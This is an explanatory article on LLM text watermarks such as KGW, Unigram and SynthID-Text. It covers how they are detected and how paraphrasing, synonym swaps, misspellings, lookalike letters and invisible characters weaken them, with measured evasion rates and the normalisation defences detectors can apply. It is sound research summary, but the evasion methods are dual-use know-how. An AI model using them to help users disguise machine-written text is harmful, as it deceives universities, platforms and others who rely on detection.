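# Removing text watermarks by paraphrasing, translation and editing

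## How a text watermark is written, detected and weakened

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a large language model leaves in its choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but a program with the right secret number, called the key, can find it by counting. Watermarks interest universities that suspect a chatbot wrote an essay, platforms that fight automated comments, and developers who want to keep machine-written pages out of their training data.

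A provider can trace machine-written text without a watermark by storing everything its model writes and searching the archive later, but it then has to keep its users' conversations. It can also train a classifier to recognise machine-written text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that such classifiers perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others. With a watermark, the provider puts evidence in the text and can calculate how often that evidence would appear by chance. But text is easy to change, and anyone who copies a watermarked passage can weaken the watermark by swapping words, paraphrasing or translating the passage before it is checked.

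Text watermarking predates chatbots, and Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe early methods that mark a finished text, for example by inserting unusual space characters or swapping synonyms. Recent work mostly concerns marks that a model adds as it generates text, and understanding these requires knowing how a model picks its words.

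### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 entries or more. Before it writes a token, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

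A watermark can be hidden in the random draw that picks each token. When a dozen continuations would all fit, nobody can tell from outside why the model produced one rather than another. But after "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", and a scheme that interferes there will either fail or produce odd prose. Every watermark of this kind therefore needs some entropy, the technical term for how much real choice there is.

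### The KGW algorithm

The scheme that later studies attack most often comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Later papers call it KGW. At each position the system does the following:

1. It takes the last h tokens and combines them with the key in a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The quantity h is the context width, and in the original experiments it was 1.
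2. It feeds that number to a random number generator, which colours a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. At that setting, green tokens with a combined 50% chance rise to 88%, while a single red token with a 99% chance falls only to about 93%. The bias therefore affects the output mainly where several tokens are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a stricter rule that banned red tokens, but rejected it because it could forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

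### The detector's test

The detector needs neither the language model nor the prompt. It splits the text into tokens, uses the key to work out the green list at each position, and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without knowledge of the lists will hit green with a fraction γ of their tokens, give or take. For a text of T tokens the expected count is γT and the standard deviation is √(γ(1 − γ)T). The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that expectation:

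z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A threshold of z = 4 therefore corresponds to 128.3 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to generate about 500 watermarked texts of this length with the same γ and δ = 2. The texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives z = 59.5 / 7.07, or about 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of them. To bring the average text under the threshold, an attacker would have to reduce its green-token count by about 32.

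Most of the texts that the detector missed had low entropy. In one, which scored −1.13, the model had reproduced a memorized sports report. In another, it had filled in a template of dates and times. The detector caught every text outside the lowest-entropy quarter.

The formula assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Barack Obama" happens to end on a green token, a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector count each repeated sequence only once.

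### Fixed lists, keyed sampling and meaning

KGW chooses the favoured tokens at each position based on the exact tokens just before it, so changing a word can also change which tokens are favoured in the words that follow. Other designs base this choice on something else.

In a fixed-list watermark, the green list depends on the key alone (h = 0). Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed this under the name Unigram in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. The system colours the vocabulary once and uses the same green list at every position. The detector applies the same z-test as for KGW. Editing a word affects only that word's colour, and shuffling the text leaves the green count unchanged. However, the list is harder to keep secret, because anyone who collects enough watermarked text may notice which words turn up too often. Zhao and colleagues accept that risk, arguing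 that a useful attack is harder to build in practice than it looks and that a provider can replace the list from time to time.

A sampling-based watermark leaves the scores alone and replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom one, which depends on the key and the last few tokens. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented the idea in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In his scheme, a keyed function gives every token in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1, and the system picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. For example, a token with p = 0.5 and r = 0.6 gets 0.36, so it is chosen over one with p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, which gets 0.35. Over many keys, each token is chosen as often as its probability predicts, so the output looks ordinary. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and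 see that the chosen tokens had unusually high ones. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal. He later said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the method requires a model that could give very many different answers to the same prompt.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, belongs to the same family but chooses each token through a tournament. In a version with three rounds, the system draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A function seeded with the key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value advances, and ties are broken at random. Each round uses a different function. The detector averages these values over all tokens and rounds, and the result is near one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30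 rounds, since more rounds give more evidence per token, though each further round adds less.

A semantic watermark makes the favoured tokens depend on what the preceding text means. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one such scheme, SIR. A second language model turns everything written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. A small trained network converts the embedding into a value close to +1 or −1 for every token, and the system adds these values, multiplied by δ, to the scores. The detector averages the values of the tokens in the text and looks for a result well above zero. Replacing a word with a synonym hardly changes the embedding, so the tokens favoured later in the text stay mostly the same. One drawback is that unmarked text of an unfamiliar kind is not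 guaranteed to average zero.

The synonym itself may still have the wrong colour. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, therefore also compute an embedding for each candidate token, so that words with similar meanings receive similar biases. Other semantic schemes work on whole sentences. SemStamp has the model regenerate a sentence until its embedding falls in a permitted region. In SAMARK, a newer scheme covered in *SemField* (2026), the permitted regions no longer depend on the previous sentence.

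Benchmarks often include two further schemes, DIP and Unbias, which reshuffle the probabilities without changing the model's average output. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both as using the preceding tokens at each position, as KGW does, so edits can disrupt them for the same reason.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a TPR means little without the FPR. At z > 4, the bell curve gives an FPR of about 3 in 100,000, so a university that ran 100,000 human-written essays through the detector should expect it to wrongly flag about three. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a target FPR of 1% for its benchmark of attacks.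 At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the same essays.

A stricter threshold lowers the TPR more when the watermark is weaker. In the 200-token experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues with γ = 0.5, raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 lowered the TPR from 98.4% to 97.8% when δ was 2, and from 76.7% to 50.4% when δ was 1. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, the bell curve gives inaccurate error rates for texts of ordinary length when the intended FPR is below about one in a million, and a test based on the exact binomial distribution corrects this.

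Many studies instead report the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but it can make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because it gives weight to false positive rates that no university would accept. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in DIP-watermarked text from OPT-1.3B with synonyms, the AUC was still 0.979, even though 59% of the texts went undetected at the threshold they had taken from the watermark's designers.

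### How much text a weakened watermark needs

An attack seldom turns every green token red. More often it leaves the text slightly greener than chance, and how much that is worth depends on how long the text is. Suppose that green tokens remain a fraction ε commoner than they would be without a watermark, so that the green count is γT(1 + ε). Subtracting γT leaves εγT, and the z-score becomes

z = εγT / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = ε√(γT / (1 − γ))

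For a given ε the score grows with the square root of the length. Solving for T gives the length at which the average text reaches the threshold:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

This formula comes from *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the KGW paper. With γ = 0.25 and z = 4, it reduces to 48 / ε².

| Green share of the text | ε | Tokens needed |
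|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 48 |
| 35% | 0.4 | 300 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| 26% | 0.04 | 30,000 |
| 25% | 0 | no length is enough |

About half of all texts will still fall short at exactly these lengths, so reliable detection takes somewhat more.

The signal that remains after a rewrite usually comes from pieces of the original that the rewriter kept. If a token and the h tokens before it survive together, the token keeps its colour. Suppose a text was 75% green, and a paraphrase preserves one such position in ten while the rest return to the chance rate of 25%. The green share falls to 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25%, or 30%, and the length needed for detection rises from 12 tokens to 1,200. Because the required length is proportional to 1/ε², halving the share of positions that survive makes it four times as long.

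This arithmetic helps to settle an apparent disagreement. Aaronson said in a 2022 talk that inserting or deleting a few words would not hide GPT's authorship, but that if someone had another AI paraphrase the output, "we're not going to be able to detect that". Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied in effect that paraphrasers reuse long words and phrases, so paraphrasing postpones detection rather than preventing it. Either can be right. A rewrite that keeps none of the original pattern has an ε of zero, and collecting more of it will not make it detectable. If the text is short, postponing detection works as well as removing the watermark. A 300-token email with a green share of 30% scores only z = 2 on average, and roughly one unmarked text in 44 scores at least that high by chance.

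### What an attacker may know or have

The weakest attacker has only the text. They may not know that it carries a watermark, or they may know this but not the hash, γ or h, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed in their follow-up. They can edit at random or rewrite everything, but they cannot check whether the watermark is still detectable. Some attacks without access to the detector also use other information, such as the original prompt or the probabilities the model gave to its tokens.

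An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key can run the same watermark with their own keys and optimise an attack against it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

An attacker with many samples of watermarked text can try to work out the watermark's rules by looking for words that follow other words more often than expected. A wider context makes this harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that tabulating every list by brute force would take as many tokens as the vocabulary size raised to the power 1 + h, where h is the context width. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 50,000 times as many at h = 2. However, partial knowledge of the rules may be enough for an attack, and it can also be used to forge a watermark in text the model never wrote.

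An attacker with access to the detector can test each attempt and keep those that evade detection. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate case and allow only a limited number of queries per text, because they assume providers will restrict use. Kirchenbauer and colleagues advised monitoring a public detector for people who submit many small variants of one passage. A provider that lets the public check texts cannot avoid this risk entirely.

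None of these attackers has the key, which would let them look up which tokens were green. More access does not always improve an attack. In their tests on KGW, Li and colleagues found that attacks that first recovered the watermark's rules often did worse than the best general rewriting when the rewritten text also had to be good.

### What counts as removal

An attack succeeds if it brings the score below the threshold while preserving the text's meaning and quality. The second condition is necessary because deleting the text would also remove the watermark. Researchers measure this preservation in different ways. Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest share of tokens that must be changed to bring the score below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues also count insertions, deletions and replacements, but concede that this count is a poor guide to paraphrase, which can change most of the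 tokens and keep the meaning.

Li and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the detector stops flagging the text and the text also earns a minimum score from Prometheus, a language model that grades writing. The quality requirement reversed the order of two methods tested on KGW text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SIRA, which rewrites only the passages that a helper model flags as suspicious, removed the watermark from 82% of the texts that the detector had caught, and DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, removed it from 78%. When only results of adequate quality were counted, as a share of all texts, SIRA fell to 42% and DIPPER to 63%. A small part of each drop comes from the larger denominator, which includes the 7% of texts that the detector had missed before any rewriting. No human graders took part, so the lower figures depend on how well Prometheus judges prose.

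Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that an attacker who already has an unwatermarked model as good as the watermarked one does not need to remove the watermark, because they can generate the text with that model instead. On their account, the attack matters mainly when the paraphraser is weaker than the watermarked model, and paraphrasing may then remove some of the quality that made the original worth taking, along with the watermark.

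## Replacing words and spans

The simplest attack on a watermark replaces one token and leaves the rest of the text alone. In a KGW text with h = 1, this affects the detector's checks on two tokens. The detector checks the new token against the same green list as before, because the preceding token hasn't changed. If the editor doesn't know that list, the new token is green with probability γ. The next token is unchanged, but the detector now computes its green list from the new token, so it is also green only with probability γ. With a context width of h, one replacement affects h + 1 scores, those of the new token and the next h tokens.

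Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this spread to later tokens attack amplification. In their example, where h is 5 and γ is 0.5, a single change gives five later tokens new lists. If all five were green before, about 2.5 of them turn red. They therefore advise a context of two or three tokens for the basic scheme.

Even an editor who knows every green list must change many tokens to remove the watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text in which every token is green, with h = 1 and γ = 0.5. An editor who replaces 200 tokens, choosing each replacement to weaken the watermark most, can turn 400 tokens red, which still leaves z at 6.3. If the editor picks blindly, only about 200 tokens turn red and z stays near 19.

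Adjacent edits weaken a watermark less than scattered ones because they disturb many of the same scores. With h = 4, twenty scattered replacements can disturb up to 100 scores. Replacing twenty consecutive tokens disturbs only 24, those of the replaced tokens and the next four.

### How much survives random replacement

Suppose an editor replaces each token with probability p, independently of the others and without knowing the lists. A position keeps its original score only if its own token and the h tokens before it all survive. Each of them survives with probability 1 − p, so the share of positions that keep their score is

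(1 − p)^(h + 1)

The z-score falls to the same fraction of its original value, and the text length needed to compensate grows as the inverse square of that fraction.

The table applies this to three context widths. The last column gives the editing rate that would lower the z-score to 4 for a 200-token text with γ = 0.5 and 160 green tokens (close to the average in the original KGW experiments).

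| Context | Scores that survive at p = 0.3 | Length needed for the same z | Editing rate that brings 200 tokens to z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (h = 0) | 70% | 2 times | 53% |
| h = 1 | 49% | 4 times | 31% |
| h = 4 | 17% | 35 times | 14% |

The formula is approximate because real edits cluster and one word may be several tokens. It also assumes that any change in the context redraws the list, which is not true of a semantic watermark. The formula also applies to sampling-based watermarks that compute their random numbers from the last few tokens, such as SynthID-Text.

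### The opposing cost and the self-hash rule

A fixed list is the best choice by this arithmetic, but a narrow context also makes the lists easier to learn. An editor who has learned them can swap a green token for one that is certainly red, instead of replacing words blindly.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a way to have a wide context without the amplification. In their self-hash rule, the colour of a token depends on the token itself and on one earlier token, which the hash function selects:

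1. The system takes the most likely next token as a candidate.
2. It combines the candidate with each of the h preceding tokens in turn, using the key, and gets h pseudorandom numbers.
3. The smallest of these numbers decides whether the candidate is green or red.
4. If the candidate is green, the system writes it. If it is red, the system tries the next most likely token. It gives up when the candidate's score falls more than δ below the best one, and then writes the most likely token even though it is red.

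An outsider who counts word pairs doesn't know which of the h earlier tokens mattered at a given position. Changing one of them often makes no difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability that it alters the colour at 1/h, so one replacement would spoil one later score on average, however wide the context.

That figure is slightly too favourable. It covers only the case where the replaced token had produced the smallest number, but the new token may also produce a number smaller than all the rest. Counting both cases gives a probability of 2/(h + 1), so one replacement disturbs somewhat fewer than two later scores. With h = 4 and p = 0.3, about 41% of the scores still survive, compared with 17% under the basic rule and 49% with h = 1. The wide context adds less secrecy than its width suggests, because the number of distinct lists is only the square of the vocabulary size, as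 in basic KGW with h = 2.

### The T5 experiment of 2023

In the KGW paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran an early test of replacement by machine. They used 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B with the same settings as in their detection test, including h = 1. They blanked out words at random and had T5-Large, a smaller model that can fill gaps in a text, suggest replacements. The attack stopped once it had replaced a set share of the tokens, called the budget. The attacker did not know the key or which tokens were green.

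| Budget | Texts detected at z = 4 | Average z predicted by (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 8.4 (measured) |
| 10% | 81.9% | 6.8 |
| 30% | 35.3% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 9.4% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 3.9% | 0.8 |

The prediction is roughly right. At a budget of 30%, the average text should score almost exactly at the threshold, and the detector caught about a third of the texts. At 10%, the attack weakened the watermark more than the formula predicts. The predicted average score was 6.8, so few texts should have scored below 5, but the detector caught only 57.7% with the stricter threshold of 5. A likely reason is that T5 could put several tokens into one gap, and the attack still counted this as one replacement.

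The AUC at this budget fell by only 0.01, while the share of undetected texts rose from 1.6% to 18.1%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues repeated the test on text generated with beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one and produces more green tokens. At a budget of 30%, the detector still caught 65.2% of these texts, nearly twice the share it caught with ordinary sampling.

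The attack damaged the prose. A common measure of this is perplexity, which rises as the words of a text become harder for a language model to predict. At the 30% budget, average perplexity tripled, rising by about 15 points. Both models are small and old, and a current model would find replacements that fit better, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much fluency an editor would lose today. The finding on green tokens should still hold, because their loss depends on how many tokens change and hardly at all on who changes them.

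### A guarantee counted in edits

Tests like this one cover only attacks that someone has tried. Zhao and colleagues wanted a bound that holds against every editor, including one who knows the green list. They state it in terms of edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

With a fixed list, one edit can cost the text at most one green token. A number η of edits to a text of n tokens therefore lowers the z-score by at most

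η / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

or 2η/√n when γ = 0.5. The published theorem gives a smaller loss, (1 + γ/2)η/√n, because its proof leaves the factor √(γ(1 − γ)) out of the z-score. The correction changes the constant and leaves the argument intact: since the z-score of a watermarked text grows with √n, the number of edits that the watermark is sure to withstand grows in proportion to the length.

The earlier text of 200 tokens with 160 green ones remains detectable at a threshold of z = 4 after any 31 edits, about 16% of its length. In KGW with h = 1, an edit can spoil two scores, so the guarantee covers only 15 edits. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their scheme twice as robust, and they note that for wider contexts the possible loss per edit grows with h + 1. An editor who works blindly needs far more changes than these worst cases (53% and 31% in the earlier table).

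The guarantee is weak for low-entropy text, which may start barely above the detection threshold and need only a few edits to fall below it. The number of edits also doesn't measure the effort they take or the harm they do to the text. Thirty-two replacements chosen using the green list might ruin a passage or go unnoticed, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. No bound of this kind is useful for paraphrases.

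### Deletions, insertions and synonyms

Deleting tokens at random weakens a green-list watermark slightly less than replacing them, because replacement adds tokens that are green only by chance. After a deletion, a remaining token keeps its score if the h tokens before it are still there. Inserting a token redraws the lists for the next h tokens and adds one token that is green only by chance, but removes nothing. With h = 1 and an editing rate of 10%, replacement leaves 81% of the z-score, while deletion and insertion each leave about 85%.

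In *RMCW*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several of these edits on texts of up to 500 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared KGW at h = 1, an Aaronson-type sampling-based watermark at h = 4, and their own scheme, RMCW. The figures are true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Edit | KGW, h = 1 | Sampling-based, h = 4 | RMCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
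| Deleting 20% of words at random | 98.2% | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Deleting half of the sentences or paragraphs | 96.4% | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| Swapping up to half of the words for synonyms | 69.5% | 21.1% | 86.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 12.2% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The column for h = 4 shows attack amplification. Removing a fifth of the words at random damaged the watermark more than removing half of the text in whole sentences or paragraphs, because scattered gaps break up many contexts, while removing a continuous block breaks only one. The difference between the first two columns also suggests amplification, but those two schemes differ in how they mark the text as well as in context width.

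RMCW has a different weakness, random deletion. It sorts the vocabulary into 17 fixed groups and favours one group at each position, following a pattern built from polynomials. The detector looks for short stretches that still fit such a pattern, allowing a few mismatches in each. A synonym affects only its own position, which helps to explain the 86.6%, although Wang and colleagues also used a stronger bias for RMCW (δ = 5) than for KGW (δ = 2). Deletion does more damage because each missing word shifts the later words out of line with the pattern. The detection rate fell from 98.8% with a tenth of the words deleted to 39.1% with half deleted.

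Dependence on position also explains a result in *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026). The paper's watermark hides a number, such as a user's ID, in the text. A secret codebook assigns each number a string of 200 bits, and the system writes one bit per token. The previous token and the key split the vocabulary into halves, and the bit decides which half to favour. To read the number back, the detector recovers the bits and finds the closest string in the codebook by edit distance.

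Janas and colleagues tested 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B, each carrying a 20-bit number, and allowed each attack to affect 10% of the tokens. They tried deletion, insertion, synonym substitution and rewriting one continuous passage. Insertion did the most harm, but the detector still recovered the right number from nearly 60% of the texts. Each inserted token adds a bit and shifts the later ones, and because the detector keeps only the first 200 bits, the end of the original string is lost. Versions of the scheme that compared the strings position by position performed much worse, because a single insertion or deletion misaligns everything after it.

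The 60% figure refers to recovering all 20 bits, which is harder than detecting whether a watermark is present, so it shouldn't be compared with the figures for KGW. A text that yields the wrong number may still be detected as watermarked. The inserted words were also chosen at random from a list of about 235,000 English words, so few readers would have taken the result for normal prose.

### What word swaps do to the text

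Replacing tokens at random is easy, but it damages the writing. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) replaced between 10% and 40% of the tokens in watermarked texts with random ones and scored passages of 100 tokens. The watermark became harder to detect as more tokens were replaced. But a single misplaced token could make a language model assign a whole passage a lower probability than human writing. A classifier they had trained on undamaged model output remained accurate throughout. An editor who uses this attack may therefore evade watermark detection but produce text that is unreadable and still recognisable as machine-written.

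Synonyms damage each sentence less, but automatic swaps still reduce the quality of the text considerably. Zhao and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the complete green list of their Unigram watermark. The attacker replaced green words with red synonyms wherever WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, offered one. The swaps lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.84, leaving much of the watermark in place, and raised perplexity from 45 to 193. When the attacker had to estimate the list from samples, the AUC stayed at about 0.93 or higher.

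Many tokens have no usable synonym, including most names, numbers and words like "the" and "of", and some words have only green synonyms. If the editor doesn't know which words are green, a fraction γ of the replacements will be green anyway. Swaps can also introduce errors. A program that picks synonyms at random may choose the wrong sense of a word, and because it leaves the neighbouring words unchanged, it can turn "strong tea" into "powerful tea". These errors accumulate with each swap.

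A paraphrasing model chooses each new word to suit the other new words around it, so it can change most of the tokens and their contexts and still produce a smooth sentence. Unlike with word replacement, the damage to the text doesn't grow in step with the number of changes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, swapping up to half of the words left 69.5% of KGW texts detectable, while paraphrasing left 12.2%. Bahri and Wieting found that paraphrasing with Gemini 1.5 Pro brought watermark detection close to chance, whereas random replacement only weakened it. The comparison is indirect because the perplexity figures come from other experiments, but all of these results favour paraphrasing.

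People who swap words by hand can avoid the wrong senses, but this takes time, and how much depends on the watermark and the length of the text. At h = 4, the formula gives about 28 blind replacements for a 200-token text, which a patient student could make in a few minutes. For an equally green 800-token text, the required editing rate rises from 14% to 25%, or about 200 replacements. With a fixed list, it rises from 53% to 76%, which amounts to rewriting the essay. Altering characters inside a word can disrupt the watermark more per change, because the word may split into several tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach directly with replacing words.

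## Misspellings, lookalike letters and invisible characters

Before a detector can check a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and the split depends on the spelling. Most common words are a single token. A misspelt word is usually missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, replacing a t in the middle of "letter" with a similar-looking character can turn one token into three: "le", the odd character and "ter". Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which "Lighthouse" goes from two tokens to nine when Cyrillic lookalikes replace its i and s.

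### Attack range

The attack range of an edit is the number of token scores it affects. Swapping one word for another has a range of h + 1. A character edit that splits a token into three affects the scores of all three fragments and the next h tokens, so its range is h + 3.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text of four tokens and h = 1. Each token carries the watermark and scores 1, so the average is 4/4.

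- If someone swaps the second token for another word, the second and third tokens lose their scores. The average falls to 2/4, a drop of one half.
- If someone changes a letter in the second token instead, the text grows to six tokens. The three fragments and the token after them score 0, and only the first and last tokens still score 1. The average falls to 2/6, a drop of two thirds.

The character edit disturbs four scores, twice as many as the other edit, but it does less than twice the damage. Each edit removes two of the text's original scores. The other two scores that the character edit disturbs belong to new fragments, which weaken the watermark only by diluting it.

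The size of this dilution is easy to estimate. Suppose an editor changes a share p of the tokens and each edit adds two tokens. The text grows by a factor of 1 + 2p. The z-score divides by the square root of the length, so the fraction of it that survives is

(1 − p)^(h + 1) / √(1 + 2p)

SynthID-Text averages its scores, so its divisor is 1 + 2p, without the root. The table compares this estimate with the drops that Zhang and colleagues measured at p = 0.1.

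| Watermark | Estimated loss, word swaps | Estimated loss, character edits | Estimated ratio | Measured ratio (OPT / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (h = 0) | 10% | 18% | 1.8 | 1.8 / 2.2 |
| KGW (h = 1) | 19% | 26% | 1.4 | 1.5 / 1.2 |
| SynthID-Text (h = 4) | 41% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.3 / 1.2 |

Character edits gain most over word swaps when the context is narrow, because a word swap does little damage there.

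### Five watermarks under character edits

In a study presented at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Zhang and colleagues generated news-style passages, mostly of 100 tokens, with OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, and watermarked them with KGW, Unigram, SynthID-Text, DIP or Unbias. In the main experiment, the attacker had no access to the detector and edited tokens at random. The character edits were typos, deleted or swapped letters, inserted spaces or invisible characters, and lookalike letters. For comparison, the same attacker replaced random words with synonyms or ran the text through a paraphraser.

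Averaged over all schemes and both models, the AUC fell from 1.00 to the following values:

| Editing rate | Word swaps | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The gap is small at every rate, but it looks larger in the evasion rates, which count the texts that fell below the threshold each watermark's designers recommended. The first figure in each cell is for OPT and the second is for Llama. The paraphraser in the last column is DIPPER, set to change roughly half of the tokens.

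| Watermark | Word swaps, rate 0.1 | Character edits, rate 0.1 | Character edits, rate 0.5 | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2% / 14% | 22% / 23% | 99% / 98% | 77% / 74% |
| SynthID-Text | 7% / 11% | 14% / 18% | over 99% / over 99% | 62% / 68% |
| Unigram | 5% / 6% | 8% / 16% | 91% / 83% | 44% / 86% |
| DIP | 59% / 72% | 66% / 82% | over 99% / over 99% | 98% / 93% |
| Unbias | 57% / 75% | 67% / 78% | over 99% / over 99% | 98% / 96% |

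At a rate of 0.1, the detectors still caught most KGW, SynthID-Text and Unigram texts. Character edits hid 17% of these texts on average, and word swaps hid 7%. Either attack hid most of the DIP and Unbias texts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that character edits beat the other attacks in every setting, but their Unigram results on Llama are an exception. Character edits to half of the tokens hid 83% of those texts, while DIPPER hid 86% and AuthorMist, a paraphraser trained to make machine text seem human, hid 88%.

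Unigram was the hardest watermark to erase. With half the tokens edited, its AUC was still 0.96 on OPT and 0.94 on Llama. KGW's AUCs were 0.70 and 0.84, respectively, and those of the other three schemes were between 0.55 and 0.61. Most of the edited Unigram texts therefore still scored higher than unmarked ones, even though 91% of those from OPT fell below the detection threshold.

However, Unigram's fixed list makes it more vulnerable to an attacker who has no detector but can compare word frequencies in marked and unmarked text. In another test, the attacker used this comparison to replace the words that the watermark seemed to make more common. This made little difference for the other four schemes. For Unigram at a rate of 0.1, the share of texts that evaded detection after synonym replacement rose from 5% to 13% on OPT and from 6% to 37% on Llama.

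Of the five kinds of character edit, lookalike letters weakened the watermark most, especially when few characters were changed, because they usually split a word into at least three tokens while the other edits typically produce two. Attackers who could query a detector a limited number of times evaded it more often than those who edited at random.

### Longer texts and denser edits

Zhang and colleagues also varied the text length from 50 to 200 tokens at an editing rate of 0.2. Evasion became rarer in longer KGW and Unigram texts, stayed level or rose slightly for SynthID-Text, and remained high for DIP and Unbias. The z-test accounts for the improvement in KGW and Unigram, since a longer text needs a smaller share of green tokens to reach the same score. (The paper states this relation the wrong way round.)

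A detector that compares an average with a fixed threshold behaves differently. More text makes the average steadier, which helps only if the damaged average still lies above the threshold. French texts from Llama fit this account:

| Evasion with character edits | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KGW, rate 0.1 | 12% | 1% |
| KGW, rate 0.5 | 98% | 91% |
| SynthID-Text, rate 0.1 | 15% | 10% |
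| SynthID-Text, rate 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

With SynthID-Text, a provider could lower the threshold for long texts and might recover some of those lost at the higher rate.

Some studies count edited characters instead of tokens, which makes the editing look lighter than it is. A token in the news text that Zhang and colleagues used has about five characters, so replacing 5% of characters can affect nearly a quarter of the tokens. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) replaced random characters with lookalikes in 200-token KGW texts from OPT-1.3B. They measured detection by a correlation that is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The correlation was 0.18 with 5% of the characters replaced and about zero with 10%. If the detector raised no false alarms, a value of 0.18 means it caught only about 6% of the watermarked texts.

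### What a detector can restore

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such surface alterations "should not pose a serious threat" to a carefully built watermark. Before computing any hash, a detector can normalise the text by ignoring extra spaces, removing invisible characters and turning lookalikes back into ordinary letters. They also argued that an attacker can't misspell many words without ruining the text.

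Unicode normalisation, the standard way to convert between equivalent characters, does not replace lookalike letters. Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character, treats some variants as equivalent, such as an accented letter stored as one character and the same letter followed by a separate accent. *Data interference* (2025), a study of faulty characters in text collections, describes the normalisation forms that convert between such variants. These forms leave a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a different letter from the Latin "a" it resembles. The detector therefore needs a separate table that pairs each lookalike with the letter it resembles.

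Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, which recognises machine-written text without needing a watermark. When they replaced 20% of the characters with lookalikes, 41% of the machine-written texts evaded it. Standard normalisation did not change that figure, but a lookalike table cut it to 2%. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a similar cleaning step for another classifier, which uses a table covering Cyrillic, Greek and stylised Latin letters and removes every invisible formatting character.

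The same repair should work at least as well for a watermark, because restoring the original letters also restores the original tokens and score. The main risk is to text that uses foreign letters legitimately. Creo and Pudasaini point out that scientific articles often contain Greek symbols, so a detector shouldn't treat every Greek letter as a disguised Latin one. It could convert letters only in words that mix alphabets.

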